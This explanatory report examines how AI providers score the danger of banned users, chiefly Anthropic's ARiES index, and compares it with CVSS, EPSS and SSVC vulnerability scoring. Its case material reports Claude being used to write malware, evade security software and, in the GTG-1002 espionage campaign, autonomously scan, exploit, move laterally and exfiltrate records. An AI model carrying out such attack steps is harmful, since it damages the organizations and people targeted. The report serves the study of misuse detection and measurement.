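# Composite risk scores for malicious users of AI systems: how to build, test and audit them, and when they mislead

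## What a danger score for AI users is and what it is used for

A danger score is a number that rates how dangerous a person misusing an AI system is. Providers, the companies that run models such as ChatGPT and Claude, ban people who use those models to write malware, run scams, spread covert propaganda or plan violence. A clumsy fraudster and a state intelligence service get the same ban, so providers have begun to grade their cases as well. The main public example is the AI Risk Enablement Score (ARiES), which Anthropic, the developer of Claude, uses to rate banned accounts from 0 to 100. Software security has relied on a comparable score for about two decades, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws in programs from 0 to 10.

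Danger scores are appealing partly because there are so many cases to review. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, or about 63,000 a day, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). Investigators can read only a small fraction of those cases closely, so they need a way to choose which ones.

### From a flag to a rating

In *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), OpenAI describes automated systems that scan what users write and do, including classifiers (programs that sort content into categories), AI models that reason about a conversation, blocklists, and hash-matching, which recognizes known files by a digital fingerprint. These systems pick up signals but often miss intent, because a novelist and a would-be bomber can type much the same question. Trained staff therefore read the flagged exchange together with the surrounding conversation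 and the user's behavior over time. They may dismiss the case, ban the account or pass the case on for deeper investigation, where staff assess the overall level of risk using "structured criteria" that OpenAI does not specify there.

Anthropic's routine is similar. According to its *Threat Intelligence* page, investigators review what the user did and how, identify who is behind the activity where the evidence allows, and ban the accounts. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) also mentions warnings and suspensions, which are lighter measures than a ban.

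Accounts that received an ARiES score went through one more stage. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) extracted the attack methods described in a written summary of each account's activity and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' tactics and techniques. Tactics are the aims an attacker pursues at a given stage, such as moving from one machine to others inside a network. The version they used had 14 tactics. Each tactic contains techniques, which have codes. For example, T1587 is developing capabilities, and T1587.001 is its subtype for writing malware. ATT&CK gives investigators at different companies common names for the same behavior, but it does not rank that behavior by danger, so anyone who builds a score on it has to get the weights from elsewhere.

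The score is several steps removed from what the user typed. A classifier catches some of the text, a summary keeps some of what was caught, and coding the summary into techniques keeps even less.

### The account and the actor

An account is only what the provider can see of a user. The actor is the person or group behind one or more accounts, and accounts and actors often do not match one to one.

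One person may hold several accounts. In June 2025 OpenAI banned a ChatGPT account whose owner later carried out the attack at Tumbler Ridge, in Canada. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told the Canadian government in a letter that the attacker had used a second account. OpenAI had a system for spotting banned users who return, but it found the second account only after the attacker's name became public.

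An account used for attacks may also belong to someone innocent. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters stole a company's API key, the credential that lets a program use a model, and used it to attack other organizations for about three weeks. A score for that account would have reflected the thieves' behavior but been attached to the company they stole from. It can also be hard to identify the organization behind a group of accounts. OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (June 2026) describes a cluster of accounts, probably of Chinese origin, whose operators wrote like people connected with the public security system, but OpenAI could not establish which institution they worked for.

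Risk scores can mislead when accounts and actors don't match one to one. An actor who spreads an operation over five accounts can seem low-risk on each of them, and five people sharing one login can look like a single, very versatile attacker. Guru and colleagues give some of their figures for 832 accounts and others for 832 actors, which in effect assumes one actor per account.

### One number out of several

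ARiES is a composite index, a single number that combines several indicators of different kinds. Suppose a tenant gives each apartment up to ten points for price, for commute and for quiet. A noisy apartment gets 9, 9 and 1, for a total of 19. Another gets 6 on everything, for a total of 18. The noisy apartment ranks first because its high scores for price and commute make up for its low score for quiet. This property is called compensation. If the tenant counts quiet double, the totals become 20 and 24 and the ranking reverses, although the apartments have not changed.

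The tenant's index is good enough for deciding which apartment to visit first, but few people would sign a lease based on it. Danger scores raise the same problem with higher stakes, because a provider can use the same score for at least four purposes.

### Four uses

Ordering investigators' work is the most modest use of a danger score, and the closest to the stated purpose of ARiES. Guru and colleagues wanted to know which actors and techniques "warrant the most attention from defenders". Only the order of the scores matters for this use, so doubling every score would change nothing. The natural test is to have investigators examine a sample of cases without seeing the scores, then compare their findings with the ranking. The sample has to include low-scoring cases, because otherwise nobody learns which dangerous users were scored too low.

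Acting on an account requires evidence that it broke a rule, and danger and rule-breaking only partly overlap. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* page lists signing up from an unsupported country as one ground for a ban, and many harmless people presumably do that. A cut-off must also keep the same meaning over time, or users who did the same thing in March and in June will be treated differently. Appeals provide a partial check on bans. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts, received 35,000 appeals and reversed about 1,000 bans, or about 3% of the appeals. That 3% is not the error rate for all bans, because there was only about one appeal for every twenty bans, and the figures don't identify wrongly banned users who opened another account instead of appealing.

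Deciding whether to refer someone to the police means judging what a person is about to do, rather than what an account has done. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations point to an "imminent and credible risk" of harm to others. In the Tumbler Ridge case, a classifier flagged the account, and human reviewers judged the violation serious enough to shut it down but found no planning that met the threshold for a referral. OpenAI has since loosened its criteria, so that a user need not spell out target, means and timing. The evidence in the file was the same, but O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the account under the new criteria.

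A wrong referral does far more harm than a wrong place in a queue. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, describes a Brazilian farmer whom police arrested over alleged plans, discussed with ChatGPT, to kill his son and attack officers. The authorities held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag. He denies guilt, and his lawyer objects that OpenAI handed over only his side of the conversation. Anthropic also makes referrals. Constantin (2026), in *‘You are never truly anonymous’*, reports the arrest of a Florida woman after the company passed on a chat in which she allegedly threatened to shoot up a sheriff's office. To show that a score is fit to guide referrals, a provider would need to know what people did after a referral and what similar people did without one. OpenAI disclosed more than 200 referrals for the third quarter of 2026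 but, as Rijo points out, did not say how many led to arrests or charges, or give figures for an earlier quarter. OpenAI says that people make these decisions with help from mental health and behavioral experts, and it mentions no numerical cut-off.

The remaining use is reporting trends to the public. In June 2026 Anthropic reported in *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) that the share of actors at medium risk or higher had risen from 33% to 56% between two half-years. Such a claim can be sound even if the individual ratings contain a good deal of error. Suppose every rating has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. That is enough to change the outcome for a single account near a cut-off, but the average over 400 accounts has a standard error of only 10/√400, or half a point. Averaging does not remove the effect of a change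 in which accounts enter the data. Guru and colleagues concede that better detection may have contributed to the rise, and they had selected the 832 accounts because enough detail was available on them. The growth in ban counts, which rose more than sixteenfold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, may also reflect a change in what was counted. The later page lists breaches of the terms of service and of regional restrictions among the grounds for action, while the earlier one named only the usage policy.

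### Construct, validity and reliability

Educational testing has long dealt with this situation, and its vocabulary fits. A construct is a quality that a score's designers want to measure but cannot observe directly, such as intelligence or dangerousness. Validity is how far evidence supports a given interpretation or use of a score. The psychologist Samuel Messick therefore argued in the 1980s that a test has no validity apart from how its scores are interpreted and used. Michael Kane later turned this idea into a working method, in which evaluators write down every step of reasoning from the observation to the decision and then look for evidence for each step, especially the weakest.

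Applying the method to danger scores shows why evidence for one use does not carry over to another. A provider that uses a score to order a queue has to believe that the summary is fair, that the score reflects the summary, and that a higher score marks a case more worth reading. A provider that calls the police because of the same score must also believe that the account belongs to the person it will name, that this person means what they typed, that they are likely to act soon, and that a visit from officers will make things better. A year of excellent results with the queue would not test those additional beliefs. Guru and colleagues say that their scores do not predict whether an attack will succeed.

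*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought this tradition to computing. One of its cases is a model that American health systems used to pick patients for extra care. The designers wanted to find the patients with the greatest needs and used predicted costs as a stand-in. Black patients had lower costs than white patients with comparable needs, partly because they had less access to care, and only 18% of the patients one such model selected were Black. The model may have predicted spending well, but it failed as a measure of need, which is what the health systems used it for.

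Jacobs and Wallach split validity into seven aspects and treat it as a matter of degree. Several of these aspects apply to danger scores. They include whether the score leaves out part of dangerousness, whether it accidentally tracks something else, such as how much text a user left for investigators, and whether it agrees with other measures of dangerousness. Jacobs and Wallach caution that agreement between two measures is falsely reassuring if both have the same flaw. If two providers' scores rely on similar classifiers, they could agree closely and share every blind spot. The list also includes the consequences of using a score, which may matter most for a police referral.

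Reliability is how far repeated or independent ratings of the same case agree. As an example of low reliability, Jacobs and Wallach cite a New York teacher with 26 years' experience whose effectiveness score was 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. They set aside agreement between different raters as less pressing for quantitative models, but it is important for danger scores because people, or language models standing in for them, write and interpret the case summaries. *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (2025), a paper on language models as judges, explains that random error damages reliability and systematic error damages validity. For example, if a classifier overrated every message in Russian by the same amount, that error would make its scores less valid but not less reliable.

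### A ladder instead of a sum

An alternative to a composite score is a single ordered scale, which ranks each case by the stated conditions it meets. The best-known example in this field is the Breakout Scale for influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway public opinion. *The Breakout Scale* (Nimmo, Brookings Institution, 2020) sorts operations into six categories. The first three depend on whether an operation has spread beyond one platform and whether it has spread beyond one community. An operation is in Category One if it has done neither, Category Two if it has done one, and Category Three if it has done both. It reaches Category Four if mainstream media pick it up and Category Five if celebrities or politicians amplify it. Category Six is for operations that trigger a policy response or other concrete action, or that contain a call for violence.

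The Breakout Scale has no weights, and a high value on one factor can almost never make up for a low value on another. An operation that stays inside one community on one platform remains in Category One however much it posts. A reader who knows the category therefore knows roughly what happened, whereas an actor can reach 56 points on a composite index in many ways. But the scale is narrow. It measures spread and treats spread as a sign of impact, so analysts never have to find out whether anyone changed their behavior. Brookings presents this as an advantage in *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale*, and it is one for investigators working in real time. The call for violence in Category Six fits poorly with this focus on spread, since an operation can meet that condition with hardly any audience.

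OpenAI uses Nimmo's six-category scale in its threat reports, but the scale fits some operations poorly. OpenAI placed the "Tech and Tariffs" operation in Category One because it was active on one platform and showed no evidence of breakout. In *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), it put a Russian operation built around a fake research institute at the "lower end" of Category Three, although the scale has no gradations within categories. The report added that the operation's significance lay less in its audience than in its infrastructure, which consisted of a website with purported experts, copied academic articles and an index of national sovereignty that flattered Russia. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues more generally that the scale suits operations that seek virality and is limited for others. A composite index could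 have given the fake institute points for infrastructure, but its designers would have had to decide how much to weight infrastructure against audience size.

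## How Anthropic scores banned accounts

ARiES rates a case out of 100, with up to 35 points for Threat, 35 for Vulnerability and 30 for Impact. These parts come from a traditional computer security formula that multiplies them to get risk. Guru and colleagues add them instead, so that a case with no known victim still gets a useful score. The ratings cover an actor's activity in the Claude chat interface, the API and Claude Code, a tool that lets the model write and run software for the user. They also draw on Anthropic's safety classifiers and on internal and external intelligence about attackers.

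### The three parts of the score

Threat covers how clear the actor's intent is, how technically sophisticated they seem, signals from threat intelligence (which could include a link to a known hacking group) and attempts to evade detection. Claude grades the sophistication by reviewing the actor's prompts and use of tools. It considers how much expertise the work requires, how skilled the operator is, whether the tools are custom-made or off the shelf, and how deep the capability goes. That grade is hard to interpret when Claude did most of the technical work, because a log full of expert commands may reflect Claude's skill more than the operator's. In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic warned that investigators can no longer reliably tell who is behind an operation from its sophistication.

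In ARiES, vulnerability means the model's capacity to enable the harm the actor asked for, together with the riskiness of the interface, whereas the word normally means a weakness in the target. The API and Claude Code get the most points for interface because actors can use them to automate attacks. This part of the score therefore depends on Anthropic's products as well as on the actor. The same plan scores higher if the actor moves it from the chat window to Claude Code, and presumably also when a more capable model comes out.

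Impact combines safety classifier scores with investigators' assessment of the consequences, to the extent that AI's involvement caused them. The consequences may be "actual or potential", so a theft adds points whether it happened or only could have.

In an invented case, a user tells Claude Code to write a program that steals saved passwords from web browsers, and says he plans to sell them. The program works, but nobody has found a victim. A rater might give 20 points for Threat, 28 for Vulnerability and 7 for Impact, for a total of 55. The total determines which of four tiers the user falls into: low, medium, high or critical.

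Guru and colleagues describe the score as a measure of "how concerning an AI-involved misuse case is", not a prediction of an attack's success. Elsewhere in the report, they say it assesses how much AI helped the actors plan their attacks, and they treat high scorers as the people who got the most uplift, meaning the most added ability to do harm. But a case can be very concerning even if Claude added little, as with an experienced spy who could have managed without it. A teenager whom Claude helped to write a first working virus got a lot of uplift and may still be a minor danger. Threat includes points for skill, which favors the spy.

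### The accounts in the data

Anthropic scored 832 accounts that it banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on cyber activity. Automated safeguards and company investigators had found the accounts. The published scores therefore cover only hackers and would-be hackers, and include no cases of fraud, propaganda or planned violence unrelated to cyber activity.

The method made it unavoidable to select accounts for their level of detail, but this probably favors people who used Claude heavily or for a long time. The median actor in the data used the model for 16 different techniques. That number is unlikely to be typical of banned accounts, because when Anthropic bans a user after two prompts, there is little activity to classify.

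The researchers recorded 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques and all 14 tactics. The average of 16.7 observations per account is close to the median of 16 techniques, so each observation probably means that a technique appeared in an account's summary, regardless of how often the actor used it. If so, breaking into one machine and breaking into a hundred by the same method are recorded identically.

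Most of the activity was preparation. According to Guru and colleagues, 560 of the 832 actors (67%) used Claude to develop malware, about 65% used it to disguise files or code, and about 55% used it to get around security software. Only 54 (6.5%) used it to move between machines inside a network, which ATT&CK calls lateral movement.

### Which actors score high

The average score was 46.8, but it was 56.4 for the 54 actors who used AI for lateral movement. The researchers found no stronger marker of a high-risk actor. Other techniques used inside a compromised network, such as stealing stored passwords or planting a web shell (a hidden script for sending commands to a server), were three to five times more common among the highest-risk actors than in the whole group. Common techniques, such as targeted phishing emails, were about equally frequent among the highest-risk and lowest-risk actors.

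Whether a ten-point gap is large depends on how widely the scores vary. Suppose, for illustration, that the lateral-movement group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 points. The group's average would then have a standard error of about 2 points, so the gap would be very unlikely to be due to chance. But about a quarter of the group would still score below the average for all actors, so lateral movement would be a useful clue to an actor's score but not a reliable way to sort individuals.

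It is also unclear whether this is a finding at all. Guru and colleagues write that lateral movement, password theft and web shells carry the highest "per-actor risk weight in our scoring". If that means actors earn points for using these techniques, the higher average is built into the score. If it only means that people who use them tend to have high scores, the result is more interesting, but it still isn't independent confirmation, because the techniques and the scores come from the same record of what each account did. An investigator who reads about an intruder moving through a network will also naturally judge the impact to be greater.

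The number of techniques an actor used was only weakly correlated with the score (r = 0.27) and accounted for about 7% of the variation in it. Technical sophistication had a similarly weak correlation with the rest of the score (r = 0.28). Skill was also only loosely related to the number of techniques. In a summary of the study, Anthropic reported that the least skilled actors used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Anthropic's explanation is that AI now does the technical work for people who could not do it themselves. The choice of accounts may also contribute, because Anthropic had excluded unskilled users who left little evidence of their activity.

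Guru and colleagues report that actors who used only the chat window, only the API or only agentic coding tools had statistically indistinguishable risk profiles. This is the oddest result, because the interface is one of the inputs to the score and the chat window earns fewer points than the other two. The interface may add very little to the total, people who used only the chat window may have scored higher on other inputs, or there may have been too few of them to tell. About 80% of the actors used Claude Code, so at most about 170 could have used only the chat window.

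### The espionage group that scored 100

One actor, GTG-1002, got the maximum score. This is Anthropic's label (GTG stands for Generative Threat Group) for a Chinese state-sponsored group that broke into government and critical-infrastructure targets in several countries. Anthropic exposed the group's espionage campaign in November 2025.

Its operators ran Claude Code on a machine with Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with hacking tools, and connected other tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that lets a model operate other software. Claude scanned dozens of services the targets had exposed to the internet. It exploited a flaw in a public web server to pass commands into the victim's internal cloud systems, collected keys and access tokens there, and used them to reach more machines. Then it gathered and compressed tens of thousands of records. People set the strategy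 and directed the final download, but Claude chose what to probe next on its own.

A count of techniques would not have shown how dangerous GTG-1002 was. The group used 30 techniques across 13 tactics, about as many as dozens of medium-risk actors, and several low-risk actors used more than 30. Guru and colleagues attribute the group's danger to its use of an AI agent to chain together the steps of an attack, and note that ATT&CK has no code for this.

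ARiES has no published indicator for it either. The points must have come from elsewhere, perhaps from the grade for sophistication, which takes tool use into account, or from the investigators' view of the impact. Since the three maximums add up to 100, GTG-1002 presumably got full marks on all three.

GTG-1002's perfect score is weak evidence that ARiES works. Anthropic had investigated and publicized the campaign months before it published ARiES, and investigators' judgment is one of the inputs. Any credible score would have put this group at or near the top, so the result is little evidence of how well ARiES scores the hundreds of obscure accounts in the middle. A perfect score also leaves no room to rate a worse case higher. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that GTG-1002's way of operating had since spread to every class of actor it investigated. If operating that way is enough on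 its own to earn most of the points, future cases could bunch up near 100, and their scores would no longer distinguish them.

### The version in Verizon's report

Anthropic gave an earlier version of the data to the telecommunications company Verizon for its annual study of data breaches. Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026) covers 793 actors from March 2025 to February 2026, with a median of about 15 techniques each. Fewer than 1% of the actors (at most seven) were in the high or critical category, and the rest were medium or low.

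If those categories are the ARiES tiers, most of the 54 actors who used AI for lateral movement were medium-risk at most, unless the last month of data was very unusual. In that case, any comparison with "the highest-risk actors" may rest on only a few cases. Guru and colleagues do not say how many actors they put in that group.

Verizon describes the rating a little differently from Anthropic. It does not use the name ARiES, and its examples of signals are the number of detection hits, technical sophistication and the platform. The number of hits would tend to grow with how much a person uses Claude, whereas the ARiES description mentions classifier scores and no count. The method may have changed between the two publications, or Verizon may have simplified it. Verizon also explains that the data include both actors who had the model write code for a technique and actors who had it carry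 the technique out, so "used AI for lateral movement" does not necessarily mean that anyone moved through a real network.

Verizon's own analysis suggests that most of this activity was conventional. The median technique was already used by 55 known malicious programs or hacking tools, and fewer than 2.5% of the techniques observed had one known example or none. Phishing made up 44% of the AI-assisted techniques for getting into a system, but its share of the break-ins in Verizon's incident data has barely changed in years. Verizon's researchers infer that AI may not be making phishing more successful against the organizations in that data, though they could not measure fraud against individuals. Anthropic says its score measures concern, and these findings are a good reason to read it that way, because what people ask a model for is a poor guide to what they achieve.

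### No scores in the later case studies

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, published three months after ARiES, describes a new set of attackers differently. It defines uplift as how much more harm an actor caused with AI than without it, and looks at AI's effect on the speed, scale and depth of an operation. The evidence is specific details of individual attacks. One intruder went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. Another attacked about thirty AI companies in four days.

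Anthropic gives no ARiES score in its accounts of GTG-20006, a Russian espionage actor whose AI agents rebuilt its malware whenever security products detected it, or of GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking group that targeted about fifty organizations. The accounts contain much more information about these actors than a score could, but readers cannot place the two on the same scale as GTG-1002.

### What the written report leaves out

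Someone who wanted to recalculate an ARiES score, or to check one, would need several things that Guru and colleagues do not give in their written report:

- The points for each item within the three parts. Clear intent could be worth 5 of the 35 points for Threat, or 20.
- The rule for missing information. When investigators don't know whether an attack had victims, Impact could get no points or some middle value.
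- How well raters agree. There are no figures on whether two investigators, or two runs of Claude, would give the same case the same score.
- The standard deviation of the scores.
- How techniques get their own scores, and whether those feed back into the scores of accounts.
- How many accounts Anthropic set aside because they had too little detail.
- Whether the classifiers, the grading model or the scoring rules changed during the year.
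- The cut-offs between the tiers.

The published results allow a rough guess at the cut-offs. In one half of the year 33% of actors were at medium risk or above, and in the other half 56% were, so the line between low and medium must be fairly close to the middle of the distribution. The average score was 46.8, so if the scores are roughly symmetrical, that line is probably around 50. Fewer than one actor in a hundred scored above the line between medium and high, so that line must be near the top of the distribution. With the lower line so close to the middle, many accounts would be within a few points of it, and a slightly harsher grade for sophistication could move an actor from low to medium risk.

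## What the record of scoring software vulnerabilities shows

Security teams have scored software flaws with CVSS since 2005, so researchers have had time to test its formula, the people who apply it and the decisions based on it. In June 2026 the US government stopped using CVSS to set repair deadlines for civilian agencies.

### From eight answers to one number

FIRST, a US non-profit that supports security response teams, maintains CVSS. To get the base score, an analyst answers eight multiple-choice questions about a flaw. Four cover how easily an attacker can exploit it. Three cover damage to confidentiality (who can read the data), integrity (who can alter it) and availability (whether the service keeps running). The remaining question, Scope, is whether the damage can cross a security boundary into other components.

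Suppose a flaw in a web server lets anyone on the internet take full control of it without logging in. Under version 3.1, an analyst would answer as follows, and each answer has a fixed value:

| Question | Answer | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector: where can the attacker be? | Anywhere on the network | 0.85 |
| Attack Complexity: does the attack need special conditions? | No (low) | 0.77 |
| Privileges Required: does the attacker need an account? | No | 0.85 |
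| User Interaction: does a victim have to do something? | No | 0.85 |
| Scope: can the damage cross a security boundary? | No (unchanged) | selects the formula |
| Confidentiality | High loss | 0.56 |
| Integrity | High loss | 0.56 |
| Availability | High loss | 0.56 |

The formula combines the three kinds of damage as 1 − (1 − 0.56)³, or about 0.915, and multiplies the result by 6.42 to get an impact of 5.87. Ease of exploitation is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or 3.89. The sum is 9.76, which rounds up to 9.8. Scores of 9.0 and above are critical, 7.0 to 8.9 high, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, and 0.1 to 3.9 low. If a victim had to open a link before the attack worked, the value for User Interaction would fall to 0.62. That change alone would lower the score to 8.8 and the rating from critical to high.

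CVSS allows less compensation between components than a plain sum, which is what ARiES uses. A flaw that does no damage scores 0 however easy it is to exploit. Each further kind of damage also adds less than the one before, with the combined value rising from 0.56 for one kind to 0.81 for two and 0.91 for three.

Version 4.0, released in 2023, replaced this formula with a ranking. According to FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023), the developers sorted 15 million possible sets of answers into 270 groups, asked experts to compare examples from the groups, and used the comparisons to rank the groups by severity. The total is so large because it includes optional answers about current threats and the organization's own systems. If an analyst leaves these blank, FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* prescribes the most severe values, which is a strict but published rule for missing information.

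FIRST also changed two questions that had caused trouble for years. It dropped Scope, and analysts now rate damage to the vulnerable system separately from damage to other systems. According to Sophos' *Prioritizing Patching*, User Interaction now has three possible answers (none, passive and active) instead of two.

### A formula without a published rationale

In 2018 the security researcher Jonathan Spring and colleagues objected that the CVSS formula was not "empirically or theoretically justified", as Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2024) report in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*. In 2021 Spring and colleagues criticized the score in *Time to Change the CVSS?* for ignoring context and consequences for human life, for example when a flaw is in a medical device.

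The complaint about the formula is hard to dispute, because the specification gives no reason for constants such as 6.42 and 8.22, or for a term raised to the 15th power that applies when the damage crosses a security boundary. According to *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (Mell, Spring and colleagues, 2022), the committee in charge of CVSS labeled a set of real flaws by severity and hired contractors to find an equation that reproduced the labels. The contractors could not match them all, so the committee accepted scores up to half a point outside the intended band. It did not publish the underlying data, so nobody else can repeat the work.

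Spring then helped Mell and colleagues test the formula he had criticized. They took 66 sets of answers that together cover 90% of the flaws in the US National Vulnerability Database. Twelve members of the CVSS committee compared these sets in pairs, judging which was more severe and by how much. The researchers merged the twelve rankings by a voting procedure, then looked for the scores closest to CVSS that fit the merged ranking. The CVSS scores differed from these by 0.13 points on average and 0.40 at most. The researchers concluded that the security community can use the formula as an "opaque box".

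This answers part of the objection, because odd constants do little harm if the results match expert opinion. But these experts belonged to the committee that maintains CVSS, and the formula could match their opinions perfectly even if they were wrong about which flaws do the most damage. The measure is also lenient, because many sets of scores fit one ranking and the researchers compared CVSS with the closest set. Finally, the experts compared ready-made answers, whereas working analysts have to come up with the answers themselves.

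### Analysts who disagree with one another and with themselves

To study how analysts answer the CVSS questions, Wunder and colleagues first asked three experienced users, then 18 more, which questions caused arguments. They chose Attack Vector, User Interaction and Scope for closer study. In the winter of 2020–21 they recruited 196 people who used CVSS at work and had an average of 6.5 years' experience with it. Each participant scored four cases from a pool of eight, working from written descriptions.

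Participants agreed least about Scope. One wrote, "If you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses." On each of the five flaws examined for this question, about 60% of participants chose one answer and 40% the other, and agreement beyond chance was close to zero.

Participants also disagreed on narrower questions. In stored cross-site scripting, an attacker plants code on a web page, and the code runs in the browser of anyone who visits. Only 58% of participants said this attack requires user interaction. In FIRST's published examples, it does, because the victim has to visit the page, but many analysts apparently thought an ordinary visit should not count. Participants split about 60 to 40 on whether a malicious PDF is a local or network attack, since it arrives over the network but does its damage on the victim's computer.

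Such disagreements can change a flaw's severity band. For example, an attacker might be able to exploit a cross-site scripting flaw without an account, causing a low loss of confidentiality and integrity but no loss of availability. The version 3.1 formula gives this flaw a score of 5.4, 6.1, 6.5 or 7.2, depending only on how the assessor rates Scope and User Interaction. The first three scores are medium and the last is high.

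Years of working with CVSS had no measurable effect on how often participants gave the answers in FIRST's guidance, but those who consulted the official documents while scoring did better. About 30% of participants had never read those documents. One participant admitted to answering that an attacker needed physical access to the machine because that answer produced the low score the participant had in mind. An investigator who has already decided that a banned user is dangerous could likewise choose answers that produce a high danger score.

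Nine months later, 59 of the participants rescored two of their earlier cases, mixed with two new ones, and 68% of them put at least one earlier case in a different severity band. Each person had two chances to change, so the share of individual ratings that changed band was lower, at 51 of 118 (43%). Of these, 27 moved up and 24 moved down, which looks more like random error than like analysts becoming stricter.

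Wunder and colleagues deliberately picked contentious questions, so their results probably overstate disagreement about ordinary flaws. Two of the four cases in the follow-up were missing precautions, such as not hiding which software version a server runs, rather than flaws an attacker could exploit directly. And 55% of the participants said coworkers always or often review their scores. Still, the study included some of the most common and harmful types of flaw. An earlier survey of 384 people by Holm and Afridi, which used mostly randomly chosen flaws and an older version of CVSS, found that 38% of ratings differed in severity from the official ones.

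Removing Scope and adding a "passive" answer for User Interaction may have made scoring more consistent. Wunder and colleagues tested only version 3.1, so their study does not show whether these changes helped.

### High scores and real attacks

Attackers never exploit most software flaws, so a security team with limited time wants to repair the ones they will exploit. In *Comparing Vulnerability Severity and Exploits Using Case-Control Studies* (2014), Luca Allodi and Fabio Massacci tested whether CVSS scores help identify those flaws. They compared exploited flaws with otherwise similar ones that had not been exploited, using the method that doctors used in the 1950s to link smoking to lung cancer. Repairing flaws because they had high CVSS scores was no better than picking flaws at random. The existence of published demonstration code was a significantly better guide, and the existence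 of an attack tool for sale on the black market was the best.

FIRST has published figures that are slightly more favorable to CVSS. Of the roughly 139,000 flaws it examined as they stood on October 1, 2023, attackers tried to exploit about 3,900, or 2.8%, over the next 30 days. A team that repaired every flaw with a score of 7 or more would have covered 82% of those, but it would have had to repair about 80,000 flaws, 96% of which had no recorded attack that month. Flaws scored 7 or above were more than three times as likely to be attacked as the rest, so the score helped somewhat to predict attacks, but not enough to plan repairs by. The contrast with Allodi and Massacci may arise because they compared similar flaws, which removes differences between kinds of software that could make a score look predictive.

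The optional adjustments in version 3.1 did little to narrow the gap. If nobody has written working attack code for the web server flaw in the example, and the server's maker has released a patch, the score drops only from 9.8 to 8.5.

### The defense of CVSS

FIRST states that the basic CVSS score measures severity, not risk. Severity covers how easily an attacker could exploit a flaw and how much damage would follow. Risk also depends on whether anyone is likely to attack and what the system is for. On this view, it is a mistake to criticize CVSS for failing to predict attacks, because the basic score isn't meant to predict them.

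This is a good defense of the score but a weaker defense of how people use it. In the survey by Wunder and colleagues, 56% of participants used CVSS in risk assessments and 59% used it to decide what to repair first. In 2019 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued *BOD 19-02*, an order that gave federal civilian agencies 15 days to repair flaws rated critical on internet-facing systems and 30 days to repair those rated high. Under that rule, an analyst who decided that a victim had to click a link would have doubled the time allowed to repair the flaw in the worked example. CISA later added a note to the order's web page conceding that the basic score alone is "insufficient to drive prioritization".

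Users know about many of these problems and mostly want to keep CVSS anyway. Wunder and colleagues report that 80% of participants considered it useful, although 85% considered it inconsistent. Several participants valued the score as a way to communicate, since it lets a software maker, a customer and an auditor discuss a "critical" flaw without learning one another's methods. Another participant wrote, "While I like CVSS for the questions it asks, I dislike the scoring."

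### Forecasting attacks with EPSS

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which FIRST also runs, estimates the probability that attackers will try to exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. The estimates come from a statistical model trained on records of past attacks and on facts about each flaw, such as who makes the software and whether attack code is public. FIRST publishes new estimates every day.

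The great advantage of EPSS is that its estimates can be checked against actual attacks. If it gives each of a thousand flaws a 10% chance of being attacked within a month, about a hundred of them should be attacked in that time. Nobody can check a severity score of 9.8 this way, because no event would show that the correct score was 8.

In FIRST's comparison from October 2023, a team that repaired only the flaws with an EPSS estimate of 10% or more would have repaired about 3,700. Attackers tried to exploit 65% of those within the month. The team would have covered 63% of all the flaws under attack. The CVSS rule would have covered 82%, but with about 20 times as much work. These results are for version 3 of EPSS, and FIRST released version 4 in March 2025.

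EPSS relies on attack records from sensors run by companies that share data with FIRST, so it may miss a spy agency that quietly uses a flaw against three ministries. It also doesn't measure damage, and it estimates the chance of attacks anywhere in the world rather than on a particular server. A hospital might reasonably fix a ventilator flaw with a 1% estimate before a flaw with a 30% estimate in the software that displays its lunch menu.

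### Replacing the number with a decision

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) still relies on questions about each flaw but doesn't produce a score. An analyst answers the questions in a decision tree, and each path ends in an action, such as monitoring the flaw or repairing it at once. Different organizations can use different trees. According to SecurityWeek, the tree CISA published for general use covers exploitation so far, technical impact, whether attackers can automate the attack, essential functions and harm to people.

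On June 10, 2026, CISA made a simplified version compulsory for federal civilian agencies. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) bases repair deadlines on four criteria:

- whether the affected system is reachable from public networks;
- whether the flaw is in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog, a list of flaws that attackers have already used;
- whether an attacker can automate all the steps needed to exploit it;
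- whether the attacker gains partial or total control.

The order replaced both the 2019 rule based on CVSS and a 2021 rule that set deadlines for every flaw in the catalog. Agencies must meet the new deadlines from December 7, 2026. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*, from a security center at Carnegie Mellon University, sets out all sixteen combinations:

| | Not automatable, partial control | Not automatable, total control | Automatable, partial control | Automatable, total control |
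|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not in catalog, not exposed | Next major upgrade | Next major upgrade | 60 days | 60 days |
| Not in catalog, exposed | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
| In catalog, not exposed | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days, plus forensic check |
| In catalog, exposed | 14 days | 3 days, plus forensic check | 3 days | 3 days, plus forensic check |

In a forensic check, the agency looks for signs that someone has already broken in, since repairing a flaw does not evict an intruder.

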